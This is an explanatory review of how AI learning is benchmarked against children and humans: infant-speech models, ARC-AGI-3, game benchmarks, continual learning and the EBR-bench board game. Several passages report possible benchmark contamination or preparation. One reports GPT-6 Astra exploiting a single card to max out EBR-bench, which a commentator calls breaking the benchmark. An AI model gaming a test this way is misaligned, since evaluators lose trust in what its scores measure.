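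Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues (2026), in *Objects Before Words*, addressed the poor match between what a child hears and what is in view. Their program picks out possible objects in each frame, follows them for a short time around each utterance, and lets the model link the words to any of them. This gives the model something like the expectation of lasting, separate objects that Spelke attributes to infants. The method improved accuracy by 2.6 percentage points over the 2024 network in a test where the model chooses among pictures. This is a small gain for such a plausible bias. If the tool that finds the objects was trained on other images, those images should count as part of the model's total experience.

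Models seem to perform worse on a larger and rougher collection. The EgoBabyVLM Challenge, from researchers at Meta, Stanford, the University of Tokyo and the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, uses about 1,000 hours of video from cameras worn by babies and young children. DonanımHaber's *En gelişmiş yapay zeka bile henüz bir bebek kadar zeki değil* reports that models did much worse on this footage than on tidy sets of images and text. In the same article, the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum says current models are good at finding patterns but don't acquire common sense or an understanding of social relations and physical events as a baby does.

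### A thousand days in eight homes

An hour or two of video a week misses almost everything a child hears. *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project* (Raviv, Hasenfratz and colleagues, 2026) describes a much denser record. A Princeton team put cameras and microphones in the main rooms of 15 American homes with 17 infants, recorded for 12 to 14 hours a day, and collected about 1.18 million hours of raw material across all devices. The median home took part for 944 days. Parents could have any recording deleted, and each child will be able to delete the whole record at 18.

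For *The Richness of Experience*, Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026) trained eight models, each on the speech around one child in a different home. The study appeared as a preprint in March and then in *Science*, according to Кузнецова–Фантони (2026) in *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев*. Each child's recordings contained between 1,900 and 6,600 hours of usable audio and roughly 6 to 27 million words. In the typical home, children heard adults speak about 3,500 words an hour. At eight hours a day, that is about 10 million words a year, which fits the estimate behind BabyLM's larger limit.

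The models trained on synthetic speech instead of the original recordings, which were full of echoes and household noise. Software transcribed the recordings, and a synthesizer read the transcripts aloud in eight female voices, one resembling the mother's. This kept the words and their order but removed the noise, overlapping speakers and natural intonation.

Each model started with random weights and no knowledge of English. One part, the encoder, cut the sound into 20-millisecond pieces and learned to sort them into 512 categories. A second part, the decoder, learned to predict which category would come next. When the decoder could reliably predict a whole sequence, such as the sounds of a familiar word, the researchers counted that sequence as learned. They delayed most of the decoder's learning until the encoder's categories had settled, because they assumed that a child needs stable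 speech sounds before learning words.

The researchers trained the model on the family's speech in the order it was spoken, starting with two simulated hours a day in the early months and rising to eight by 14 months. At the end of each day, they replayed segments from earlier days, averaging 34 words each, with recent days more likely to be chosen than distant ones. They compare this replay to the way sleep seems to strengthen memories. Every week, they tested the model on the following week's speech before training on it.

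The model for a child referred to as Coral could distinguish most English speech sounds after 10 to 12 months of simulated time. By about 15 months it had learned 38 of 39. The missing sound, in the middle of "measure", was too rare in the recordings. The average across all eight models was 37.5. Over two years, Coral's model also learned nearly all of the 649 words on a standard checklist and thousands of words in all.

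Replay made a large difference. With one to five exposures to each day's amount of speech, the model hardly learned any words, while 25 to 30 were enough and more added little. The amount of speech mattered too:

| Share of Coral's daily speech | Checklist words learned by 24 months |
|---|---|
| 10% (just under an hour a day) | None |
| 30% (about 2.6 hours a day) | 80 of 649 |
| 70% | About 90% as many as with all the speech |

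The model needed even more input to learn rare words. With half of the daily speech, it acquired only 19% of the vocabulary it learned from the full amount.

The network trained on Sam's video learned words from 61 hours, while Coral's model learned no checklist words from several times as much speech. The two had different tasks. Sam's network was given separate words and linked some of them to pictures, whereas Coral's model had to discover from continuous sound that there were words. So the same number of hours can be ample for one part of learning a language and far too few for another.

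Replay also affects how a tester should count experience. If the model processes each day's eight hours of speech 25 times, it processes 200 hours of audio for each day of a child's life. The input is still realistic because the family supplied only eight of those hours, but the replay is a guess about what a sleeping brain does. BabyLM's organizers considered dozens of repeated exposures implausible. Their cap would still allow this model in the larger track, because 25 passes through Coral's roughly 20 million words total 500 million, half the limit.

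### How far the models resemble the children

Raviv and colleagues also compared each model with the child from the same home. Parents reported every month which checklist words their child understood. The models and the children reached the same share of the list an average of 22 days apart, and the models of slower children were also slower. But the researchers had used the children's progress to set the models' timing, so the match is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be that the models learn as the children do.

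They did this partly through the number of times the model updates its weights per hour of speech, *U*. If a child had heard *H* hours of speech by the age at which it understood 50 words, and *X* is the number of exposures, then the number of updates up to that age is:

$$S = H \times X \times U$$

The encoder needed about 100,000 updates to settle, so the researchers chose *U* to make *S* roughly that large at the child's own 50-word age. Suppose *X* is 25, and one child reached 50 words after 1,000 hours and another after 1,500. The first child's model gets 4 updates an hour and the second's gets about 2.7, so the second model would learn more slowly even if both heard the same speech. The researchers also set the decoder's schedule by the age at which the child knew half the list, and chose between 25 and 40 exposures to give the closest match.

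Raviv and colleagues suggest that these settings could represent real differences between children. The matching ages cannot confirm that, because the researchers used those ages to choose the settings. The timing comparison also relies partly on estimates, since reports of what the children understood stopped at 16 months and the researchers extended each child's curve from there. A better test would set a model's timing from a child's first words and then check it against new reports from the following year.

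Some results are harder to attribute to the fitting. The same architecture worked in all eight homes, replay and the amount of speech had large effects, and the longer-trained models learned nouns in an order close to the children's. That order could still depend mainly on how often people say each word, which any statistical learner would pick up.

"Learning a word" also means different things for the child and the model. A parent ticks "dog" when the child seems to know what it refers to. The model gets credit when it has confidently predicted the sounds of "dog" in at least 15 places, which it could do without connecting them to an animal. The 2024 network did connect words to what they refer to, but the words were typed. None of these models learns words and their meanings from household sound.

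If a model with random weights learns the sounds of English from one family's speech, then that speech contains enough information for a learner of this kind, and a detailed inborn list of those sounds isn't necessary. That counts against the strongest claims about innate knowledge of language. It doesn't show that a child learns by the same method, because different procedures can extract the same pattern from the same data. A failure would show even less, because the model or the recordings might be at fault, or the model might lack a bias that infants have.

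Raviv and colleagues list grammar and the practical use of language as the next steps, along with real noise, vision and social context. BabyLM's models have learned a good deal of grammar, but from text that is mostly unlike what a toddler hears. Nobody has shown that either kind of training would also work for school lessons, where a learner has to follow an explanation, notice what it has misunderstood and build on what it learned the year before.

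### Looking, acting and getting an answer

Even a perfect recording of childhood would leave out the child's role in shaping it. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Psychology Professor Casey Lew-Williams Seeks to Understand Babies’ Brains* describes a study of babies and parents playing together, in which the babies' brain activity tended to run slightly ahead of the parents'. Babies often choose what to attend to, and their parents follow. If a girl reaches for a cup and her father says "cup", she hears the word because she was interested in the cup.

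Head-camera video preserves some of this, because Sam chose where to point his head. The network received the footage but could not look longer at something it had failed to recognize, pick up a toy to see the back, or hold out an object so that someone would name it. The Princeton models had even less to work with, because they received speech from near the child without any view of what people were looking at. Raviv and colleagues suggest that a later version could act in its surroundings and learn from the results. That version would need a simulated household or a real one, because a recording can't respond to what the learner does.

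## Learning unfamiliar games

A game responds to what the player does, unlike a recording. If the game is also new, neither a person nor a machine has practised it or knows its rules at the start, and a tester can give both the same move limit and count how many moves each needs. They still start with different knowledge, because the person has spent years among solid objects and a pretrained model has learned from its training text.

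### The ARC puzzles

The best-known series of such tests began in 2019, when Chollet published his ARC puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. In the same paper he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids with up to 30 by 30 coloured cells. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as "fill in every closed shape", and apply it to a new grid.

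The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, describes the history of the series in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In 2020 the winner of the first competition solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. Similar methods dominated for three more years. In 2024 test-time training, in which a model trains briefly on the examples in the puzzle it is about to solve, raised the best score to 53.5%. OpenAI's o1 and o3 then showed that reasoning models could make progress too.

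ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It has the same format, but its rules involve more steps, and people take about 300 seconds per puzzle instead of 30. The best entry in that year's competition solved 24%. By July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2.

The foundation doubts that these scores reflect only learning from the examples in each puzzle. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the correct colour for each number in the grids, although the prompt had neither mentioned ARC nor explained the numbering. The model had evidently seen ARC material in training, though this doesn't show how much that material contributed to its score. Developers can also have a model write millions of similar puzzles, check its solutions automatically and train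 it on the correct ones. A hidden puzzle is then much less novel for that model, even if nobody has leaked it.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the static puzzles with 135 small games. Twenty-five are public, 55 are "semi-private" for testing commercial models over the internet, and 55 are fully private for the competition. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, has at most five keys and an undo button, and can select a cell. Nothing happens between turns, so quick reactions don't help. The model is told in the prompt that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but it has to discover what counts as winning.

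The designers tried to exclude cultural knowledge, so the games contain no letters, numbers, pictures of real things such as keys, or conventions such as green for "go". Players need to understand only persistent objects, simple geometry, basic physics and the idea that some things pursue goals, a set much like Spelke's core knowledge. To check that two games differed enough, the designers asked whether one program that played both could be at most half as long as two separate programs combined. If it could, the games were probably too similar.

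Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far. The designers wanted random play to win a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, though they allowed a higher rate on opening levels. In the public game ls20, random play wins the first level once in 355 attempts.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports on 458 members of the public who tried the games at a testing centre in San Francisco (the technical paper gives the number as 486). They received the same information as the models and had one attempt at each game. Sessions lasted 90 minutes, and the median attempt took 7.4 minutes. Participants earned about $130, plus $5 for every game they finished.

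When ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game finished it. In the published results for the 25 public games, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished the game r11l, but only two of fourteen finished bp35. The private games are harder. Alberto therefore overstates human performance in the newsletter article *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, which says that humans reliably score above 90%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

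### Scoring by moves

The score depends on how many moves the player makes on first meeting a game, including any moves spent finding out how it works. If *h* is the human baseline for a level and *a* is the number of moves the AI needed, the level's score is:

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

Suppose the human baseline is 10 moves. A model that takes 100 moves scores (10/100)², or 1%. One that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 12 scores 69%. A model that takes 9 would score 123%, but the cap reduces this to 115%. (The formula printed in the paper caps the ratio before squaring it, which would allow 132%, but the paper's text and ARC Prize's announcement both put the maximum at 115%.)

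Squaring is meant to penalize a player that tries everything until something works. To limit the cost, the official test also stops a model once it has made five times the human median number of moves on a level. On a level with a baseline of 10, a model would therefore stop at 50 moves and never reach 100. In practice, a completed level is worth at least 4%, and an unfinished one is worth nothing.

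Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more, and the weights in a six-level game add up to 21. A player that matches the human baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/21, or 29%. A player that finishes all six levels but takes twice as many moves as the baseline scores 25%, although it has arguably learned more about the game. An overall score therefore doesn't show what share of the games a model can finish. A second cap prevents very fast play on some levels from making up for levels the player never completed.

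In April 2026, ARC Prize changed the baseline for each level from the second-best human result to the median among the people who completed the level, because it had found a level where a lucky early choice could determine the lowest possible number of moves. It also raised the cap on a level's score from 100% to 115%, so that one weak level would no longer keep an otherwise excellent player below 100%. ARC Prize says the changes together raise scores by about half a percentage point.

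That matters little for a high score, but it changed the ranking of the models at launch. In the original scores, reported in The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37% and Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.25%. In the April version of the paper, Opus 4.6 leads with 0.50% and Gemini has 0.40%.

### From 0.5% to 62.7%

Scores rose quickly over the following six months. The results for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol come from Alberto, the one for Claude Opus 5 from The Decoder, and the latest from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

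| Model | Score in the standard test |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% |

A model could score 62.7% either by finishing every level with about 26% more moves than the human baseline or by playing most games perfectly and failing the rest.

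These scores all come from ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that controls a model's memory, tools and inputs during a test. ARC Prize also tested Astra with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing memory, and its best score there was 99.9%. In one of these runs, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

The two harnesses differ mainly in what the model can keep from one move to the next. In July, after GPT-5.6 Sol had done poorly, OpenAI explained that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness removed the oldest part. OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarized older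 material instead of losing it. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

Headline comparisons often mix these conditions. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, which are widely contrasted, came from different harnesses. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Sol's score comes from the public games, which are easier.

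### Memory, preparation or learning

Better memory handling explains most of the difference between Astra's two scores. With the same weights, Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness even with reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% in the standard harness at maximum effort. A person who forgot after each move why they had made it would also play badly, so it seems fair to let a model keep its reasoning. According to The Decoder, Chollet accepts general settings available to every user but rejects software built for the benchmark.

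*ARC-AGI-3* gives a good reason for that distinction. Researchers developed harnesses for three public games and then tried them on the others. A harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of the game tr87, but the model scored 0% in bp35 with or without it. Neither game was one of the original three, so the harness's programmers had supplied a strategy that worked in one new game and failed in another. If a test allowed such help, its scores would partly reflect the programmers' work.

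However, memory handling can't explain the rise within the standard harness, where GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Astra, from the same company, scored 62.7%. The Decoder reports a dispute about whether the test connected to OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features available for Claude. The dispute makes comparisons between OpenAI and Anthropic less certain, but the interface can hardly account for a more than hundredfold increase between two OpenAI models.

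Developers may also have prepared their models for this type of game. According to The Decoder, Opus 5 was Anthropic's first model developed after ARC-AGI-3 and its format became public, so the company could have trained it on similar games without seeing the private ones. Anthropic hasn't explained the gain. Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning, provides some evidence of preparation. Opus 5 did about as well on it as Fable 5 and Kimi K3, and its lead over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. As Ning says, this pattern fits training on similar games, but it can't show what Anthropic used.

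Astra came out later still, so the same doubt applies to it. Training on a thousand similar games could teach a model to try each key once before doing anything else, or to look for an object that moves when it presses a key. But the model would still have to find out during play which of many possible rules holds in a private game, unless the designers had reused rules from earlier games.

Astra's notes suggest how it does so. ARC Prize found that it recorded objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans in a shorthand it made up for each game. In one game, it noted where each control was and what pressing it did, then listed a sequence of planned moves. Once a leading model had worked out a game's mechanics, it generally played about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected machines to need many more exploratory moves than people, even in games the machines could solve. In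 a statement OpenAI published at Astra's launch, Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, credits the model with a step change in how efficiently it learns new environments.

Kamradt's claim holds if efficiency is measured in moves. The score doesn't count thinking, so a model can consider hundreds of possibilities before each move without penalty. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per attempted game before bonuses. Prices don't measure computation directly, but these show how much the count of moves leaves out.

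The scores can't show how much of the rise each explanation accounts for. To separate the explanations, a tester would need to run older and newer models, in the same harness and with full memory, on a new kind of game designed after their training had ended. A large lead for the newer models would then be much harder to attribute to preparation.

Even perfect results would demonstrate only learning that takes a few minutes. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence, and it notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike the real world.

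### Popular games, rebuilt

The ARC designers avoided anything that resembled an existing game, but Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *AI GAMESTORE*, sampled games that people already enjoy. They argue that people invent games to practise skills they need in life, so a system that could learn any human game would have most of the abilities people have. They deliberately depart from Legg and Hutter's universal measure, which gives most of its weight to environments nobody would want to play.

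The researchers started from about 7,500 popular titles on Apple's App Store and the PC games shop Steam, and kept 100 that a person could play within a few minutes. A language model wrote a simplified version of each, and the researchers played it and asked for corrections. This took about half an hour per game. People who later compared video clips judged the rebuilt games to be close to the originals in their mechanics and the mental skills they required.

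Ying and colleagues recruited 106 people, who each played ten games for two minutes per game. Seven models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, had the same two minutes of game time. Because the models were too slow to play continuously, the game paused every second while they chose their next actions. They could also keep notes. The human median on each game counted as 100, and the researchers combined the 100 results with a geometric mean:

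$$\text{overall score} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{100} s_i\right)^{1/100}$$

Here *s*ᵢ is a model's score on game *i*, with a minimum of 1. A geometric mean weights low scores heavily. For example, a model that scored 20 on two-thirds of the games and 1 on the rest would get about 7 overall, although its ordinary average would be nearly 14.

The best model scored 8.5. All seven models showed the same uneven pattern. They scored less than 1% of the human median on 30% to 40% of the games, 10% to 30% of it on most of the others, and above it on a few easy ones. They did worst on games that required memory, planning or learning how the game world works. Slow reactions were probably not the main cause of the low scores, because the models did about as badly on puzzles and turn-based games.

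People and models had the same amount of game time, but many models took at least 20 minutes to get through two minutes of play, so the people had much less time to think. The people had an advantage too, because most adults have played similar games. We can't use a single score after two minutes to separate what players already knew from what they learned. The published score curves help a little, since people's scores kept climbing while the models' often stopped rising early. The tests date from February 2026, and all seven models are older than those in the ARC-AGI-3 table, so the results are weak evidence of how the newest models would do.

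### Starting from random weights

The models tested in AI GameStore and those in the ARC-AGI-3 table were all pretrained. Agents that start from random weights are closer to a newborn, and some of them learn games surprisingly fast.

The usual test is Atari 100k, a set of 26 old video games. The agent gets 100,000 actions in each game, or about 1 hour and 51 minutes of play, since each action lasts four frames at 60 frames a second. Scores are usually scaled so that 0 matches random play and 1 matches a human tester who has had about two hours of practice.

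*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reported a mean of about 2.4 and a median of about 1.3 on this scale. Its agent learns a model of the game that predicts the consequences of its actions, and it searches through imagined moves before making a real one. The agent beat the human tester on 15 of the 26 games. The mean is much higher than the median because the agent scored many times the human result on a few games. It did very badly on others, such as the detective game Private Eye, where rewards are rare and it scored about 100 points, compared with nearly 70,000 for the tester.

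This is strong evidence that a machine without learned knowledge can match a person's sample efficiency on some tasks, even though the person has a lifetime of experience. But the agent trains a separate network for each game, and each network can play only that game. Researchers have also been refining their methods on the same 26 games for years, so some knowledge of what works on Atari has probably entered the agent's design, much as chemistry lessons could enter the outer loop that Dupoux and colleagues describe.

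A similar system won a 2025 preview competition for the ARC-AGI-3 games. It was a small convolutional network that learned by reinforcement which actions would change the picture. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games, more than any leading language model scored on the full test at launch, although the two sets of games are different. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, it mostly explored as many actions as possible to find a winning combination by chance.

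Longer tasks need more experience. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap trained an agent called Dreamer 4 on about 2,500 hours of recordings of people playing Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build things. The agent first learned a model of how the game responds to actions, called a world model, and then practised only inside that model. Finding a diamond in Minecraft takes a long chain of steps. In the real game, where the agent saw only the screen and used a mouse and keyboard, it found one in 0.7% of hour-long attempts.

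The recordings Dreamer 4 learned from amount to about 160 days of play at sixteen hours a day. A person needs far less practice to find a diamond, and Dreamer 4 also had skilled players to imitate. A tester would have to count Dreamer 4's practice inside its world model separately.

Pretrained models have gone much further in Minecraft. Playground.ru's *Команда из четырех ИИ-агентов Gemini 4 Argon полностью прошла Minecraft* reports that four agents based on Google's Gemini 4 Argon killed the game's final dragon after 27 hours and 605 deaths. They received coordinates and inventories as text and acted by writing programs, 2,783 in all. To find a hidden fortress, one agent threw two special items from different places and calculated where their paths crossed, a trick experienced players know. The agents had presumably read many descriptions of Minecraft in training, so this tells us much more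 about using knowledge than about acquiring it.

EfficientZero V2 and Dreamer 4 are therefore the relevant evidence about learning from a near-blank start, despite their weaker results. Astra and the Gemini agents are evidence about a later stage, when an educated learner meets something new. A test of the whole course from near-blank start to professor requires both abilities in one system.

### Puzzles made for human eyes

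A different objection is that the ARC puzzles favour learners that see as people do. Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, treated each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle as a picture to transform into another picture. They trained an image network from random weights on ARC puzzles alone, with only 18 million weights and no language. A single network solved 54.5% of the puzzles, and a combination of networks solved 60.4%, about the same as an average person.

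The network succeeded partly because of assumptions that suit pictures. For example, its designers built in the grid's two dimensions, and moved and resized the puzzles during training so that the network would learn to ignore position and scale. A language model that reads a grid as a row of numbers has to discover that two cells in neighbouring rows touch. A learner may therefore score low because it lacks human visual priors, even if it learns well in other ways.

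Chollet and his colleagues would probably reply that they chose these priors on purpose, because the puzzles are meant to compare learners that share them. *ARC-AGI-3* adds that perception was not the barrier for the language models, because Opus 4.6's score in a game could rise from 0% to 97.1% when only the harness changed. Astra's results support this point. It needed fewer moves than people, even though the test gives models a text version of each frame and shows people a coloured picture.

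The reply is less convincing for a learner with a near-blank start, which may not have these priors yet. If it did badly, a tester wouldn't know whether it learned slowly or had not yet learned to see. To find out, the tester could borrow from the masked platform game of Dubey and colleagues and rearrange the cells of an ARC-AGI-3 game in a fixed random order. This would break up every shape on the screen but leave the game's rules and shortest solution unchanged. If people's lead over the machine disappeared in the scrambled version, much of that lead had come from already knowing how to see.

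## Keeping and building on what was learned

A model can forget one ARC-AGI-3 game before the next begins without penalty, but education is cumulative. A whole-course test therefore has to check, over a long sequence of subjects, that the learner still knows the early ones and can use them to learn the later ones.

### Why new training can erase old skills

Most of a neural network's weights contribute to many skills, and the basic training procedure does not protect what the network learned from earlier data. Training on new data can therefore make old skills much worse, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

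A network with only two weights is enough to show this. Suppose it multiplies each of two input numbers by a weight and adds the results. In task A, the input is (1, 0) and the right answer is 1. In task B, the input is (1, 1) and the right answer is 0. After learning A, the network has weights of (1, 0), so its answer to B is 1, which is too high. Both weights contribute equally to B's answer, so training lowers both by the same amount until the answer is right:

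$$(1,\ 0) \rightarrow (0.5,\ -0.5)$$

The network now gets B right, but its answer to A has fallen from 1 to 0.5. Weights of (1, −1) would solve both tasks, so the network had enough capacity for both. Training on B alone corrected only its errors on B, so it did not reach those weights. If the trainer had mixed examples of A and B, the network would have reached (1, −1).

The Princeton models of household speech relied on replay, which mixes old examples in with the new ones. Someone has to store the old data and pay to train on it again, and both costs grow as the education gets longer. Another remedy for forgetting is to limit how much training can change the weights that matter most for old tasks, but this also makes it harder for the network to learn new things. Researchers call this the trade-off between stability and plasticity.

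### Three places to keep new knowledge

Developers of current systems can avoid overwriting anything in the weights by leaving new information in the model's context, the text it is working with. The model can then reread the exact details. But the context window, the most text a model can take in at once, is about a million tokens in leading models, far less than a person takes in over a long education. When the context fills up, the software usually compacts it, replacing older material with a summary that leaves things out.

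Notes in files or a database last longer. They can grow almost without limit, but the model has to decide what to write down and later find the right note among many. Notes can also interfere with one another. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) reports an experiment with twelve rounds of code repair in which several families of tasks recurred. The researchers kept the agent's stored skills the same and changed only which tasks could retrieve them. That change alone determined whether a skill that helped within its own family improved or harmed overall performance. An agent can therefore get worse at one kind of task by learning another, even if its weights stay frozen and nobody deletes a note.

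The remaining option is to continue training, so that new knowledge goes into the weights. The model then doesn't have to look it up, and the knowledge takes up no room in the context, but catastrophic forgetting becomes a danger.

### Gain, retention and transfer

Suppose a learner takes courses in algebra, calculus and physics, in that order. It sits all three exams, each marked out of 100, before the first course and again after each course. For each subject, the last row gives the marks of fresh learners who took only that course.

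| | Algebra | Calculus | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any course | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| After algebra | 80 | 20 | 15 |
| After calculus | 72 | 75 | 30 |
| After physics | 60 | 70 | 85 |
| Fresh learner, this course only | 80 | 55 | 60 |

The gain from experience is the improvement from a period of study, such as the 70 marks from the algebra course. Retention is how much of a result remains after later learning. By the end, the learner had kept 60 of its 80 marks in algebra (75%) and 70 of its 75 in calculus (93%). Transfer is how much earlier learning helps with something new. The learner scored 20 marks more than a fresh learner in calculus and 25 more in physics. Transfer can also be negative, when old habits interfere with new learning.

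The learner's final average of about 72 would hide the loss of a quarter of its algebra, so testers have to keep retesting old subjects. Many existing tests don't do this. *Benchmarking Continual Agent Memory for Online Learning, Transfer, and Forgetting* argues that researchers often test an agent's memory offline, as a fixed add-on, which hides how it reorganizes and forgets material over time. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, similarly argue that most published gains from automatic methods for improving agents come from optimizing an agent once against a fixed benchmark, so they don't show whether the agent would keep improving.

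### One board game, many times over

The research organization Epoch AI built EBR-bench to measure how much a model improves by practising one long task, and introduced it in the report *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026). The agents play Earthborne Rangers, a card-based game about exploring a wilderness and pursuing objectives. Epoch chose the game because it needs little spatial reasoning and is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorized it. One playthrough of the part Epoch uses takes a person two to four hours, and mastering the game can take dozens of playthroughs.

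Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* tested agents on a game that they played 10 or 30 times, with access to the rulebook, a card database and the map. The agents knew that only the final 20% of playthroughs would count. Once the software had compacted the earlier text, they could keep specific information only through their notes. Over 30 playthroughs, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not improve, and they stayed far below the 20 out of 21 objectives that one experienced player achieved. The newer models scored somewhat better than models from a year earlier, but only because they started higher.

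Much of the trouble was with basic tactics. Damage in this game removes cards from the player's deck, and the in-game day ends when the deck is empty. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round to damage and gets about 15 rounds a day. A player who moves at random loses 3.5 cards a round and gets about five rounds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 each lost 2.1 cards a round and got fewer than eight rounds, and neither learned to do better.

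The agents also experimented little. Players build a deck before each playthrough, and the strongest deck may allow twice the score of the weakest. There are 32 broad types of deck, but agents tended to stay with a few, and Opus 4.8 tried far fewer decks than some older models. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes rushed through playthroughs 21 to 24 to reach the ones that counted, wasting its last chances to practise.

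Later in July, Epoch introduced a better measure of learning. It takes the better of a model's last two scores in a run of ten playthroughs and subtracts the better score from a separate run of only two, in which the model has to do well immediately. A model therefore gets no credit for already being strong. At the end of July, scores on this measure were still zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives in one setting, and other frontier models had gained two or three.

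The launch finding is therefore out of date, although the gains come from quite short periods of practice. Epoch also tried runs of 18 playthroughs, but the extra ones added little. It stopped those runs in September, so newer models might benefit more.

Fifteen people with varied experience of the game also played Epoch's version, for up to 60 hours each, though two dropped out early. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, frontier models have averaged above the human median and occasionally matched the best players. Comparing how much people and models learned is harder. A person can't be reset to a fresh start, so Epoch subtracts people's scores on their first two playthroughs from their scores on their last two. That could inflate the human figure, because people knew their early scores wouldn't count, though Epoch saw no sign in the records that anyone had wasted the early playthroughs.

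Astra got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting a single card, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, the profile page of one of the benchmark's researchers. The card lets a player avoid much of the game's difficulty with damage and travel. Earlier models had used it, but not to its full potential. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, calls Astra's strategy a creative way to break the benchmark, but the best human player had relied on the same card. Epoch has since banned the card because it wants to measure more than the discovery of one trick.

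Finding the trick could still have been real learning, but an agent could also have worked it out from the card database before its first move. The high score alone doesn't show which happened. Telling the two apart would require Astra's score with the card in a run of two playthroughs.

Generality Labs, which Epoch hired to audit the benchmark, thought the set-up made learning harder than necessary. Agents left contradictions in their notes and filled the notes with irrelevant anecdotes. The auditors suggested making the agents reorganize their notes regularly, but Epoch declined because it considers maintaining notes part of the ability being measured. This seems right for a whole-course test too, since university students have to maintain their own notes, although school pupils get more help.

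### Different problems with something in common

EBR-bench repeats one task, whereas an education consists of different but related tasks. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) contains six sequences of related problems, in software engineering, radio monitoring, disease forecasting, database queries, sales forecasting and poker. A tester can't build such a sequence from ordinary benchmark questions, which are meant to be independent, so that answering one teaches little about the next.

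In the database sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar collection of product reviews. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher for using fewer. The designers gave the tables and columns obscure names and stored prices in cents for electronics but dollars for other goods. An agent that works out these conventions early can answer later questions much faster. Halfway through, the designers rename tables and change formats, so some of what the agent learned is no longer true. Domain experts checked that each sequence was realistic and that experience should help.

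The researchers ran each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once with a fresh start on every problem. The normalized gain is:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{\bar{r}_{\text{experienced}} - \bar{r}_{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\max} - \bar{r}_{\text{fresh}}}$$

Here each *r̄* is an average score and *r*ₘₐₓ is the highest possible score. If a system averages 0.2 from a fresh start and 0.4 with experience, and the maximum is 1, its gain is 0.2/0.8, or 25%.

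"Full context" in the table means the model kept the whole record of its earlier work. A notepad is a set of notes that the model rewrites as it goes. Mem0 automatically extracts memories and retrieves the most relevant ones, and ACE maintains a playbook that it updates after each problem. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which compacts long conversations.

| System | Model | Gain | Cost per run |
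|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30.40 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $38.60 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.30 |
| Full context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.40 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $31.50 |
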